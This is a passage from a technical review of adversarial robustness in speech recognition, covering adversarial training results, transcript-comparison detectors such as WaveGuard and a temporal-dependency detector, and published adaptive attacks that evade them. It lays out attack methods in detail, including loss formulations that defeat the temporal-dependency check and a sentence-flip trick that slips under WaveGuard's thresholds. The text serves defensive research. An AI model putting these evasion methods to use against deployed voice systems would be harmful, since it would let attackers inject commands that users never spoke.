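All four became much more robust and lost less than two points of clean accuracy. The large networks kept more of their accuracy under attack, which is a problem for keyword spotting because it usually runs on small devices. Training a small network to imitate a robust large one isn't enough to make it robust. In a 12-label version of the task, networks trained by standard distillation from an adversarially trained teacher got at most 7 percent right under attack. The small network has to train on attacks itself, as it does in VIC-KD,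 which also trains it to match the teacher's internal representation. VIC-KD raised XVector's accuracy under attack from 80 to 86 percent.

*Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues, October 2026) ran a broader test with louder perturbations, at an SNR of 30 dB. It used four 50-step attacks on every clip, each from two starting points, and counted a clip as correct only if the model withstood all of them. It compared full adversarial training of wav2vec 2.0 for each task with a method that takes less compute. This method trains the network once, on 100 hours of unlabeled speech, to keep the outputs of all its layers steady under attack. Each later task needs only a small classifier trained on clean speech.

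| Task | Ordinary training, clean / attacked | Cheaper method, clean / attacked | Full adversarial training, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | 95.2% / 5.5% | 92.3% / 67.4% | 91.0% / 82.9% |
| Recognizing the intent of a command | 94.1% / 2.7% | 91.6% / 66.7% | 90.8% / 77.5% |
| Recognizing one of four emotions | 67.5% / 0.8% | 64.0% / 29.6% | 62.6% / 38.7% |

Full adversarial training was the most robust on every task, including a fourth, speaker identification. It took 10.7 hours per task on a graphics card. The other method took 18.9 hours once, plus about 0.4 hours per task for its last training stage, so it takes less total time from roughly the second task on.

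Training a network only to keep its outputs steady under attack is not enough, because it can become perfectly steady by producing outputs that don't depend on the speech. Mousavi and colleagues normally also require the network's outputs for clean speech to stay close to their original values. Without that requirement, the outputs moved even less under attack, but average accuracy fell by 19 points on clean speech and by 30 points under attack.

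### Full transcription

Results for whole sentences are weaker. In *MIXPGD*, Huq, Zhang and Hu (2023) trained the same small CTC recognizer in five ways on LibriSpeech and attacked each version with full access to its weights:

| Training | WER, ordinary speech | WER, 20 attack steps | WER, 100 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.8% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| FGSM | 33.7% | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| PGD | 33.2% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
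| Feature scattering | 30.0% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| mixPGD | 29.0% | 35.3% | 35.4% |

Feature scattering trains a model on perturbations that change its output as much as possible, regardless of the correct transcript. MixPGD combines this goal with the usual CTC loss. PGD training nearly halved the word error rate under attack but caused about 15 percent more errors on ordinary speech, while mixPGD avoided almost all of that increase.

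The perturbation limit was only 0.00004. If it applies to audio samples scaled to a maximum of 1, it is little more than the smallest step a 16-bit file can store. At this limit, single-step training did as well as PGD training, but this may not hold for louder attacks. Perturbations computed on a different recognizer raised the feature-scattering model's WER to 58 percent, more than any white-box attack did, so its white-box results probably overstate its robustness.

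Joshi and colleagues used a far better recognizer, a Conformer trained on 960 hours of speech, and a limit of 0.01, or −40 dB. They fine-tuned it with 7-step PGD. They also tried placing a denoising network in front of the recognizer and training either both networks or only the denoiser on new attacks against the whole system. All defended versions added very faint random noise. The adaptive attacks were targeted and covered 100 clips:

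| System | WER, no attack | WER, 7 attack steps | WER, 500 attack steps | WER against the target, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.5% | 64% | 98% | 41% |
| Denoiser trained on old attacks | 4.6% | 41% | 94% | 55% |
| Fine-tuned recognizer | 5.0% | 40% | 69% | 91% |
| Denoiser and recognizer trained together | 5.2% | 12% | 62% | 98% |
| Only the denoiser trained on new attacks | 5.7% | 10% | 25% | 100% |

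The last two systems seemed almost equally good against seven-step attacks, the length used in training. Against 500-step attacks, one got more than 60 percent of the words wrong and the other 25 percent, so training against short attacks can leave a model open to longer ones. The most robust system made about a quarter more errors on ordinary speech than the undefended recognizer.

The high error rates against the target are weaker evidence of robustness than they seem, because the attack was poor at producing the target even without a defense. Its target WER on the undefended recognizer was 41 percent, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack on DeepSpeech produced an exact match every time. Each attack step was a fifth of the allowed limit, which was perhaps too coarse to produce an exact sentence. At a limit of 0.1, well beyond the range used in training, the target WER was 10 percent for the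 fine-tuned recognizer and 16 percent for the undefended one, so fine-tuning no longer helped.

### Does robustness carry over to other perturbations?

Developers train on one kind of attack and hope the model will resist others. *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025), which uses PGD training for a pronunciation classifier, says robustness to PGD is commonly found to generalize to many perturbations.

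This seems to hold for perturbations that stay within the limit used in training. One of Mousavi and colleagues' attacks shapes its noise to hide it from the ear. Their less compute-intensive method kept 79.5 percent accuracy on keywords against this attack and 69.5 percent against the standard gradient attack. But both attacks had to stay at 30 dB, and an attacker who used psychoacoustic hiding to keep a louder perturbation from being noticed would exceed the limit used in training.

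Liao and colleagues tested adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small in 2026. The table shows the WER on LibriSpeech for one of them; three other versions gave similar results:

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| PGD | 61.1% | 8.7% |
| VMI-FGSM, a gradient attack designed to transfer between models | 78.8% | 30.3% |
| Universal noise placed before the speech | 99.5% | 6.1% |
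| Change to speech features | 75.4% | 71.3% |

The last attack, their own, changes a recording's encoded features instead of adding noise to its waveform. It encodes the recording with WavLM, changes the features by at most 10 percent, and turns them back into sound with a vocoder, a network that generates audio from such features. Rebuilding the audio without attacking it gave a WER of only 6.6 percent, so the changed features cause the damage. Ten volunteers found 86 percent of the attacked clips indistinguishable from the originals and transcribed the attacked speech with a WER of 5.5 percent. Resynthesis can alter the waveform substantially while barely changing what people hear, so a limit on how much each audio sample can change doesn't cover this attack.

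Even the good results in the table are provisional, because Liao and colleagues computed every attack on the undefended Whisper-small. An adaptive attacker would target the retrained model, for example by computing a new universal noise on it. The tests in *aaeCAPTCHA*, where a website perturbs audio puzzles to stop bots, show that this can make a large difference. PGD training helped all the tested recognizers solve puzzles made against the original DeepSpeech, but when the website made 500 new puzzles against the retrained DeepSpeech, that recognizer solved none.

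Signal-processing attacks such as Kenansville, which removes faint components of speech, are even harder to train against. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, trained keyword models on audio altered by the same attack the models would face. The models became only slightly more robust, and their accuracy on ordinary clips fell from 85 percent to between 78.6 and 37.8 percent, with larger drops when more was removed from the training audio. Abdullah and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because it used only 20 clips per keyword.

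## Detectors that compare transcripts before and after a change to the audio

Adversarial training aims for a correct transcript even under attack. A detector only has to notice that something is wrong. One simple design compares a recording's transcripts before and after a slight change such as compression, and rejects the recording if they differ too much. To stop an adaptive attacker, it needs three premises to hold:

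- A slight change to an adversarial recording changes its transcript a lot.
- The same change barely affects the transcript of an ordinary recording.
- No quiet perturbation makes the recognizer output the attacker's sentence both before and after the change.

### Why adversarial outputs are unstable

Attacks that minimize the perturbation leave the clip close to the boundary where the output switches back. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) uses this closeness to recover the original label. The method takes an input that a detector has already flagged and attacks it again until its label changes. If the first attack stopped just past the boundary, the new label is usually the original one.

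Most tests of the method used images, but one used 1,000 audio clips of ten spoken commands. The method restored the correct label to at least 97.9 percent of the clips for each of five white-box attacks. The audio test did not cover transcription or an attacker who knew about the method.

In the image tests, the method did poorly when an attack went further past the boundary. Single-step attacks aimed at the model's fifth most likely label needed large perturbations, and the method restored only 12 to 17 percent of those images. The first premise therefore holds mainly for perturbations that are as small as possible.

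### Voting among transformations

*Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita, 2018) presents an early detector of this kind for spoken commands, which flags a clip if a transformation changes its label. The transformations were four codecs (MP3, AAC, Opus and Speex, an older codec for internet calls), a band-pass filter, and a combination that shifts the sound between stereo channels and makes the clip 1 percent longer. The test used 1,800 ordinary clips and 1,800 adversarial ones from the genetic attack.

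Speex worked best on its own, catching 88.5 percent of the adversarial clips, while the band-pass filter caught only 40.6 percent. Rajaratnam and colleagues then combined all six transformations in a vote. Flagging a clip when at least two of them changed its label caught 91.2 percent, less than three percentage points more than Speex alone, with a precision of 93.5 percent. These figures imply false alarms on about 6 percent of ordinary clips, roughly the same as with Speex.

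The classifier had correctly labeled only 40.4 percent of the ordinary clips that the detector wrongly flagged, compared with 92.7 percent of those that passed. Ordinary clips are also unstable when the model is close to getting them wrong, so the assumption that their transcripts are stable depends on how well the recognizer handles the speech.

Rajaratnam and colleagues found that the adversarial clips their detector missed had more of their perturbation at low frequencies. They warned that attackers could evade the vote by concentrating the perturbation in the range of human speech, but they did not run an adaptive attack.

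### How WaveGuard works

WaveGuard, the detector by Hussain and colleagues, applies the same idea to full transcripts. If $f$ is the recognizer and $g$ the transformation, it flags a recording $x$ when

$$\mathrm{CER}\big(f(x),\,f(g(x))\big)>t$$

The threshold $t$ lies between 0.26 and 0.48, depending on the transformation and the recognizer. In one example, a room-robust attack made Lingvo transcribe a clip as "hey google cancel my medical appointment". After rounding, the transcript became "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". Six edits over 43 characters give a CER of 0.14. The threshold for rounding was 0.26, so the detector would not flag this clip.

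Three of the five transformations are simple. One rounds samples to 6 bits, which leaves 64 levels. If the levels are evenly spaced, they are 1,024 apart on a 16-bit scale. Another resamples the audio to 6,000 samples per second and back, which removes everything above 3,000 Hz. The third uses a pair of filters to weaken very low and high frequencies, with cutoffs that depend on the recording's average frequency.

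The other two transformations reduce the recording to a compact description of the speech and rebuild the sound from it. Mel extraction-inversion works as follows:

1. Compute log-mel values in 80 bands, as many recognizers do, and discard the phase.
2. Undo the logarithms and estimate the strength of each frequency from the bands.
3. Estimate a matching phase, for example with the Griffin-Lim algorithm. It starts from a guess, converts the spectrum to sound and back, keeps the new phase but restores the known strengths, and repeats.
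4. Convert the finished spectrum to sound.

Suppose two frequencies in the same band have strengths of 3 and 1, and the band stores only their sum, 4. Strengths of 1 and 3 give the same sum, so the inversion cannot recover the original values and may produce 2 and 2. A perturbation that only moves energy within a band, or only changes the phase, is therefore lost.

Linear predictive coding (LPC) treats speech as a sound source, such as the buzz of the vocal cords, passing through a filter, the vocal tract. It predicts each sample from the previous 20:

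$$x(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{20}a_k\,x(n-k)+e(n)$$

The coefficients $a_k$ describe the filter, and the remainder $e(n)$ is the source. WaveGuard processes the recording in these steps:

1. Cut the recording into windows of 25 milliseconds that overlap by half.
2. In each window, find the coefficients that make the average of $e(n)^2$ as small as possible.
3. Discard the source and put random noise in its place.
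4. Pass the noise through the filter and join the windows.

The output sounds like a whisper because it keeps the resonances that distinguish speech sounds but loses the pitch. For example, if LPC predicts each of the samples 100, 90, 81 and 73 from the one before it, the best coefficient is 0.900. If an attacker raises the 81 to 84, the coefficient rises only to 0.902, so the change almost disappears. A perturbation survives only if it alters the coefficients enough to affect the recognizer's transcription.

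### Tests with oblivious attacks

Hussain and colleagues used 100 clips from Common Voice. They attacked DeepSpeech with the Carlini-Wagner attack and a universal perturbation, and Lingvo with Qin and colleagues' hidden and room-robust attacks. The table gives the AUC:

| Transformation | Carlini-Wagner | Universal | Hidden | Room-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
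| Rounding | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mel inversion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LPC | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Almost any transformation exposed the targeted attacks. The universal perturbation was harder to detect because it garbles the original sentence instead of replacing it with an unrelated one, so the transcripts before and after the transformation are more similar. The sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate, since even with zero false alarms on 100 ordinary clips, the true rate could be as high as about 3 percent.

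*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) also found resampling and mel inversion effective against most existing attacks, though both badly degraded the sound. The degradation matters less for a detector, which uses the altered copy only for comparison. A similar method works for speaker verification, where *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021) compares the verifier's scores before and after resynthesis.

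### The adaptive attack on WaveGuard

Hussain and colleagues ran their joint attack, which tries to make both transcripts equal the target, on DeepSpeech. They began with a limit of 500 on the change to each sample. Mel inversion and LPC withstood this, so they repeated the attack with higher limits:

| Transformation | Starting limit | Average loudness | Exact target before change | Exact target after change | AUC |
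|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | −45.3 dB | 100% | n/a | n/a |
| Filtering | 500 | −44.1 dB | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Rounding | 500 | −36.7 dB | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Resampling | 500 | −32.7 dB | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | −29.4 dB | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| LPC | 500 | −29.4 dB | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
| LPC | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
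| Mel inversion | 4,000 | −15.1 dB | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |
| LPC | 4,000 | −16.7 dB | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |

The attack needed barely more distortion to break filtering than to fool DeepSpeech alone. To break rounding and resampling, it had to raise the perturbation's peak by factors of about 2.7 and 4.2, but the peak stayed below −31 dB, about the level of background noise in a quiet room. An AUC below 0.5 means the adversarial transcripts changed less than the ordinary ones, so the detector did worse than guessing.

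The rounding results also show how much a better attack can reduce the perturbation needed. Yang and colleagues' attack, which changed samples only by whole rounding steps, needed a perturbation of about −10 dB. Hussain and colleagues used straight-through gradients and needed only −36.7 dB, even though their rounding was probably four times as coarse and the transcripts before and after rounding had to match.

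Mel inversion and LPC were much harder to evade. Their AUC fell to about 0.5 or below only when the perturbation's peak was 27 to 30 times the peak needed to fool the undefended recognizer.

However, the AUC understates how many adversarial clips got through at lower volumes. In the oblivious test, both methods classified all the ordinary and Carlini-Wagner clips correctly, so they raised no false alarms at the chosen thresholds. Hussain and colleagues kept those thresholds for the adaptive test, where LPC's accuracy was 86 percent at −29 dB and 72.5 percent at −23.5 dB. Because none of the errors were false alarms, 28 and 55 percent of the adversarial clips passed. For mel inversion, the shares were 9 and 32 percent.

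An attacker who needs the exact sentence must produce a clip that both transcribes to it and passes the detector. At −23.5 dB, 72 percent of the clips aimed at LPC produced the exact target before the audio was changed and 55 percent passed the detector, so at least 27 percent did both. LPC was therefore already unreliable at a volume well below −16.7 dB, where its AUC collapsed.

### Whether mel inversion and LPC really force loud attacks

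A plausible reason these two methods are harder to evade is that both discard most of the detail where a faint perturbation can hide, so the attacker has to change the broad features of the sound. Hussain and colleagues gave the attacker the same noise that the detector used for LPC, so randomness does not explain why LPC was harder to evade.

But the attack's search may also have been poor. With a limit of 500, the attack produced the exact target on the untransformed audio for only 34 percent of the clips aimed at mel inversion, although an average peak of 81 is enough to do this on every clip when there is no detector. Some of the failures may come from a conflict between the two goals, since a change that helps one transcript can spoil the other, but on most clips the attack reached neither goal. A different weighting of the two losses or a longer search might have done better.

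The attack also used a stricter success condition than it needed. WaveGuard tolerates a CER of 0.33 with mel inversion and 0.38 with LPC, so the second transcript only has to resemble the target. But the search lowered its distortion limit only when both transcripts matched the target exactly, so it never tried to reduce the distortion in clips that passed the detector without two exact matches.

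A poor gradient can make a defense look stronger than it is. An earlier version of the attack on LPC used straight-through gradients, and the detector caught every adversarial clip even with a limit of 16,000, at which the perturbation was louder than the recording. When the attack differentiated through LPC instead, it evaded the detector at −16.7 dB. The gradient for mel inversion may have a similar weakness, because it passes through the repeated steps of Griffin-Lim. The loudness figures for both methods are therefore upper limits on what an attacker needs, although *aaeCAPTCHA* later cited changes above 2,000 per sample as a requirement for evasion.

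Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022), in *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, tested whether mel resynthesis itself stops attacks. They rebuilt the audio with neural vocoders instead of Griffin-Lim, then transcribed it once with DeepSpeech2, which they had fine-tuned on rebuilt speech. They ran untargeted PGD through the whole system, limiting the perturbation to an L2 norm of 1.5, or an SNR of about 28 dB for a ten-second clip with an RMS of 0.1.

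| Defense | WER, no attack | WER, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 87.9% |
| MelGAN vocoder | 14.8% | 84.2% |
| MelGAN with noise added to the mel features | 16.0% | 52.4% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over five draws | 16.0% | 63.3% |
| WaveGAN vocoder (100 clips instead of 500) | 17.6% | 39.2% |

MelGAN, which uses no random input, gave almost no protection, so the mel representation can carry a fairly quiet perturbation that ruins a transcript. WaveGAN did much better, but it takes random noise as an extra input. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that this noise gave the attacker a slightly different gradient at every step, a problem that averaging might overcome. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* reports that targeted attacks mostly failed against a WaveGAN vocoder even when they optimized through it, but the noise may explain that result too.

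These results make it less likely that mel inversion alone is a strong barrier to attacks. They do not refute WaveGuard's results, because causing errors is easier than making two transcripts match a chosen sentence.

A better attack might search only among recordings that resynthesis barely changes. The attacker would alter the mel spectrogram instead of the waveform and build the audio from it, so most of the perturbation would survive another round of inversion. Nobody appears to have published such an attack on WaveGuard, or any stronger adaptive attack on its mel or LPC version.

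The closest published test used Liao and colleagues' attack on speech features. WaveGuard's preprocessing lowered Whisper-small's WER under this attack only from 75.4 to 57.0 percent, while ordinary speech had a WER of 6.8 percent after the same preprocessing. It worked far better against PGD, lowering the WER from 61.1 to 15.5 percent. But Liao and colleagues used WaveGuard to clean the audio and did not compare transcripts before and after, so a detector might still have flagged many of these clips. They also do not name the transformation they used.

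### Attacks that change only a few words

WaveGuard measures how much a transcript changes, which gives an advantage to attacks that stay close to the original sentence. *Catch Me If You Can* (Wu and Rajan, 2022) tested WaveGuard against an untargeted attack that needs no gradients. The attack finds sounds that are masked by louder ones, then either amplifies them to just below the hearing threshold or deletes them. On DeepSpeech, the attack produced a word error rate of 39 to 44 percent. WaveGuard's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.56, little better than guessing, although the attack was not designed to evade it.

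In the same test, WaveGuard had an AUC of only 0.67 against the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with the 0.99 to 1.00 that Hussain and colleagues had measured. The choice of target sentences probably explains much of the difference. Hussain and colleagues used unrelated commands such as "browse to evil dot com", while Wu and Rajan used the garbled transcripts from their own attack, which still shared many words with the originals. Even if a transformation fully restored the original transcript, the CER between the transcripts before and after the transformation would often be small.

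An attacker can exploit this without knowing the transformation. Suppose someone says "turn off the alarm" and a perturbation makes the recognizer write "turn on the alarm". Even if the transformation removes the perturbation completely, the two transcripts differ by only two edits over 18 characters, a CER of 0.11. That is below every threshold Hussain and colleagues used, so WaveGuard would accept a command with the opposite meaning.

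## Detectors that check consistency over time

WaveGuard gets its second transcript by altering the sound. In 2018 Yang and colleagues proposed a detector that gets one by leaving out the end of the recording. It transcribes the opening part of a clip on its own and compares the result with the opening of the full transcript. They call the property it tests temporal dependency, because each stretch of speech is related to what comes before and after it. The detector has three premises:

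- A recognizer transcribes the opening of an ordinary recording in much the same way whether or not it receives the rest.
- A perturbation computed for a whole clip stops producing the attacker's words when part of the clip is missing.
- An attacker cannot make the opening and the whole clip agree without making the perturbation much louder.

### How the detector works

The detector cuts the recording $x$ after a share $k$ of its length, usually half, and transcribes both the opening $x_{\text{pre}}$ and the whole clip. It then takes as much text from the start of the full transcript as the opening produced, here called $y_{\text{pre}}$, and flags the clip when

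$$d\big(f(x_{\text{pre}}),\,y_{\text{pre}}\big)>\theta$$

The distance $d$ is the word or character error rate between the two texts, and $\theta$ is the threshold.

In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, DeepSpeech transcribed an ordinary clip as "then good bye said the rats and they went home". It transcribed the first half alone as "then good bye said the raps", which differs from the start of the full transcript in one of six words, a WER of 17 percent. After an attack, DeepSpeech transcribed the whole clip as "this is an adversarial example" but the first half as "thes on adequate". None of those three words matches "this is an", so the WER is 100 percent.

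The code that Yang and colleagues published cuts the longer transcript to the length of the shorter one before counting edits, so if the opening produces no text, there is nothing to compare. An attacker who knows where the audio is split could therefore try to make the opening transcribe as silence and put the command after the split.

Liu and Ditzler explain in *Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency* why the check works on DeepSpeech. One part of DeepSpeech's network processes the clip forward and another processes it backward, and each keeps a hidden state, a running summary of the audio it has processed so far. Removing the end of the clip changes the summary that the backward part uses when it reaches the opening. The transcription of ordinary speech usually stays the same, but an adversarial clip's transcription may change because the attack tuned its perturbation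 to the old summary. The detector therefore needs a recognizer that uses later audio, since a network that used only earlier audio would produce the same output for the opening after the cut, whether or not the clip was adversarial.

The detector had an AUC of 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech against the Carlini-Wagner attack when the cut was at the halfway point. Later cuts worked about as well or slightly better. A small neural network that Yang and colleagues trained to separate ordinary from adversarial clips had AUCs of only 0.71 and 0.65. The detector also flagged every clip they tried from CommanderSong, an attack that hides commands in pop songs, but they gave no false-alarm rate for ordinary songs. They left out one-word commands, which are too short for the method.

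### The first adaptive attacks

Each of the two transcripts has its own CTC loss, and an attacker can lower both without differentiating the comparison between the texts, as in the joint attack on WaveGuard. Yang and colleagues thought the detector would be hard to attack because that comparison has no usable gradient. Of the three attacks they tried, only the last lowered both losses.

The segment attack perturbed only the opening of the recording. It succeeded on one clip in 50 from each dataset. The speech recognizer transcribed a clip that ended with roughly the words "lost in reverie" as "this is an adversarial losin ver", because the second half still contained the original speech.

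The concatenation attack perturbed the two parts separately and then joined them. In one version, each part had to produce its share of the target sentence. In the other, the first part had to produce the whole sentence and the second part nothing. Both versions failed. For example, two parts that were transcribed separately as "this is an" and "adversarial example" became "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift" when joined. The attack had optimized each part without the audio that would surround it.

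The combination attack perturbed the whole clip at once and minimized

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c\,\Big(\ell(x+\delta,\,t)+\ell\big((x+\delta)_{\text{pre}},\,t_{\text{pre}}\big)\Big)$$

where $t_{\text{pre}}$ is the opening of the target sentence $t$. The attacker could include several splits in the loss, and the defender could use a fixed split or draw one at random between 0.2 and 0.8 for each clip. The table shows the detector's AUC on LibriSpeech, measured with the WER:

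| Splits in the attack | Detector at 1/2 | Detector at 2/3 | Detector at 3/4 | Detector at a random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.889 |
| 1/2 and 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.536 | 0.942 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.653 | 0.633 | 0.785 |
| Five splits from 1/2 to 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.723 | 0.715 | 0.734 |
| Random splits | 0.880 | 0.922 | 0.952 | 0.873 |

When the attacker knew where the audio would be split, the detector performed little better than guessing. At the halfway split, its AUC was 0.518 using the character error rate instead of the WER. Random splits seemed to solve the problem, and Yang and colleagues concluded that this version was robust in all cases. The AUC of about 0.87 in their summary comes from the test in which the attacker also used random splits.

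A stronger attack on the random version used five fixed splits and lowered the AUC to 0.734, even though all five lie in the second half of the clip. A detector that draws splits between 0.2 and 0.8 makes half of its cuts in the first half, where this attack had not optimized against any splits.

### How Tramèr and colleagues broke the detector

Tramèr and colleagues studied thirteen defenses, and this detector was the only one for audio. They thought the combination attack was almost exactly the right one, which made its failure suspicious. Because the attack had no limit on distortion, solutions certainly existed, and an AUC of 0.87 meant that the attack had failed to find them.

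Tramèr and colleagues suspected two sources of error in the attack by Yang and colleagues. A single constant controlled both transcript losses, where they would have expected a separate weight for each, and the attack was probably built on the Carlini-Wagner code, which is complicated and hard to debug. Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code, and Tramèr and colleagues never identified the original error.

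They rebuilt the attack as described, with one loss for the full clip and one for the opening:

$$L(x')=\ell\big(f(x'),\,t\big)+\ell\big(f(x'_{\text{pre}}),\,t_{\text{pre}}\big)$$

They planned to add a separate weight only if this version failed. It did not fail, so the shared constant was probably not the original problem.

The choice of $t_{\text{pre}}$ matters because if an attacker copied the detector's comparison into the loss, the search would have conflicting goals for much of its run. The detector compares the opening with the current full transcript. Suppose the speaker says "turn off the kitchen light" and the target is "open the front door". At the start of the search, the full transcript is still the original sentence, so the copied comparison would pull the opening toward "turn off the", while the loss for the full clip would pull the same audio samples toward "open the".

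Tramèr and colleagues instead optimized the opening of the clip toward the start of the target transcript from the first step, since the full transcript must eventually match the target. They used as many characters of the target as the opening currently produced. If the first half of the clip currently produces ten characters, the attack optimizes it toward the first ten characters of the target, "open the f". The attacker then doesn't have to decide in advance how much of the sentence belongs in the first half.

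To defeat a detector that splits the audio at a random point, the attackers ran the attack on cuts at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 of the audio's length at the same time. They hoped the audio would also pass at the points in between, and their tests confirmed that it did. They lowered the distortion limit only when the full transcript equaled the target and the transcript of each opening section exactly matched the start of the target.

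Every clip produced the target sentence and passed the detector. The median peak of the perturbation was 46 units on the 16-bit scale, compared with 41 for the undefended recognizer, an increase of

$$20\log_{10}\frac{46}{41}\approx 1.0\text{ dB}$$

This small increase is an upper limit, because the attack allowed no mismatch even though the detector tolerates some. For comparison, the adaptive attack on WaveGuard's rounding version needed almost 9 dB more distortion than an attack on the recognizer alone. The temporal-dependency detector is broken, because an attacker who knows about it needs hardly any extra distortion.

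Choosing the split point at random added little protection because the point is a single number in a short range, and nearby split points leave almost the same audio. A few well-spaced points can therefore represent the whole range.

### Other attacks designed for consistency

Two other attacks from 2020 tried to make the perturbation more like speech, without adding the detector's comparison to the loss. Both lowered the AUC, but by less than optimizing the openings directly did.

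Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*, limited the change to each audio sample to a fixed share $B$ of that sample's own value:

$$\left|\frac{\delta_i}{x_i}\right|<B$$

With $B=0.2$, the attacker can change a sample with value 1,000 by up to 200 and one with value 10 by up to 2. Pauses therefore stay nearly silent, and the perturbation rises and falls with the speech. The limit guarantees an SNR of at least 14 dB. The attack made Wav2letter+, a convolutional recognizer, transcribe a clip as "transfer to bob ten dollars" and its first half alone as "transfer to bob".

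The detector's AUC was 0.524 with the cut at the halfway point and between 0.57 and 0.77 with four later cuts. Zhang and colleagues compare these results with AUCs of 0.93 to 0.955 for the Carlini-Wagner attack, but those figures match the ones Yang and colleagues measured on DeepSpeech. Some of the drop may come from the recognizer rather than the attack. A convolutional network bases each output on a limited stretch of audio, so cutting off the end may disturb it less than it disturbs DeepSpeech.

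Liu and Ditzler attacked DeepSpeech itself by making its output depend less on the hidden state. In each step $t$, the recurrent part of the network multiplies the current input $x_t$ by a set of matrices $W_z$ and the neighboring hidden state by matrices $U_z$, then combines the results. Their attack adds a term to the usual loss:

$$\sum_{z}\sum_{t}\Big(\lVert U_z h_t\rVert_2^2-\lVert W_z x_t\rVert_2^2\Big)$$

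Lowering this term reduces the influence of the hidden state $h_t$ and increases that of the current input, so the transcript of the opening changes less when the end of the clip is missing. For the target "hello google please cancel my medical appointment", the first half of one clip made this way gave "helo google please cancel m", while the first half of a clip from the Carlini-Wagner attack gave "strage inlee".

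On 100 Common Voice clips, the detector's AUC against this attack was 0.66 with the WER and 0.62 with the character error rate, compared with 0.94 and 0.92 against the Carlini-Wagner attack. The perturbation was also louder, averaging −30 dB instead of −45 dB, and 21 percent of the words in the full transcripts differed from the target. The indirect approach therefore added 15 dB and the detector still did better than guessing, whereas Tramèr and colleagues evaded it completely by adding about 1 dB.

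### Kenansville and consistent errors

All these attacks make the recognizer output a chosen sentence. An attacker who only wants to spoil the transcript may not need to consider consistency. The Kenansville attack by Abdullah and colleagues, for example, removes faint parts of the speech that people hardly miss. Its name comes from a recognizer that transcribed "no evil" as "Kenansville".

The basic version splits the audio into frequencies with a Fourier transform and deletes those whose strength $|F_k|$ is below a threshold:

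$$F'_k=\begin{cases}F_k & \text{if } |F_k|\ge\theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The attack deletes frequencies weaker than a threshold and turns the rest back into sound. Suppose a sound has four components with strengths of 100, 40, 6 and 3, and the threshold is 7. The attack deletes the last two, which hold 45 of the sound's 11,645 units of energy (strength squared), so the change has an SNR of about 24 dB. A second version splits the sound into patterns computed from the recording itself and deletes the weakest.

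The attacker needs no gradients. The attack raises the threshold if the transcript is still correct, and lowers it to restore some quality if the transcript is wrong. This search took at most 15 queries per clip. On 1,000 common English words, both versions could make each of five recognizers, including two from Google, wrong at least 85 percent of the time. Abdullah and colleagues limited the distortion to the average level that speech compression causes in 2G phone calls.

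Abdullah and colleagues also asked people to transcribe a phone conversation after altering parts of it. The 61 participants who finished were right 98 percent of the time on unaltered audio and 90 percent on altered audio. The researchers call this difference ($p=0.024$) insignificant because they had set a limit of $p<0.01$. It would be significant under the more common limit of 0.05, so the attack may make speech slightly harder for people to understand too.

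To test the temporal-dependency detector, they made 266 attacked clips and collected 534 ordinary ones, then sent Google's speech service the first half of each clip and the whole clip. They excluded the one-fifth of attacked clips that produced no text, since two empty transcripts always agree. On the rest, the detector's AUC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

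The detector probably fails because the attack makes the recognizer consistently wrong. If the recognizer gets a word wrong because faint detail is missing, it will often make the same mistake when the rest of the sentence is removed. The detector only looks for disagreement between two transcripts, so it can't catch an error that appears in both. However, Abdullah and colleagues did not test whether the detector catches targeted attacks on Google's service, so the recognizer may also contribute to the detector's failure there.

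Adversarial training did little against the attack either, as their keyword models described earlier showed.

### Results on newer recognizers

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, used the temporal-dependency detector as a comparison for their own. They ran it on seven recognizers of three designs, including wav2vec 2.0, with speech in English, German, Italian and Mandarin. For each attack and recognizer, they used 100 ordinary clips and 100 attacked ones of at most five seconds. None of the attacks took the detector into account:

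| Attack | Goal | Average AUC | Range over the recognizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | Chosen sentence | 0.953 | 0.856 to 0.994 |
| Psychoacoustic hiding | Chosen sentence | 0.959 | 0.856 to 0.994 |
| PGD | Errors | 0.743 | 0.652 to 0.859 |
| Kenansville | Errors | 0.783 | 0.716 to 0.896 |
| Genetic | Errors | 0.550 | 0.505 to 0.601 |

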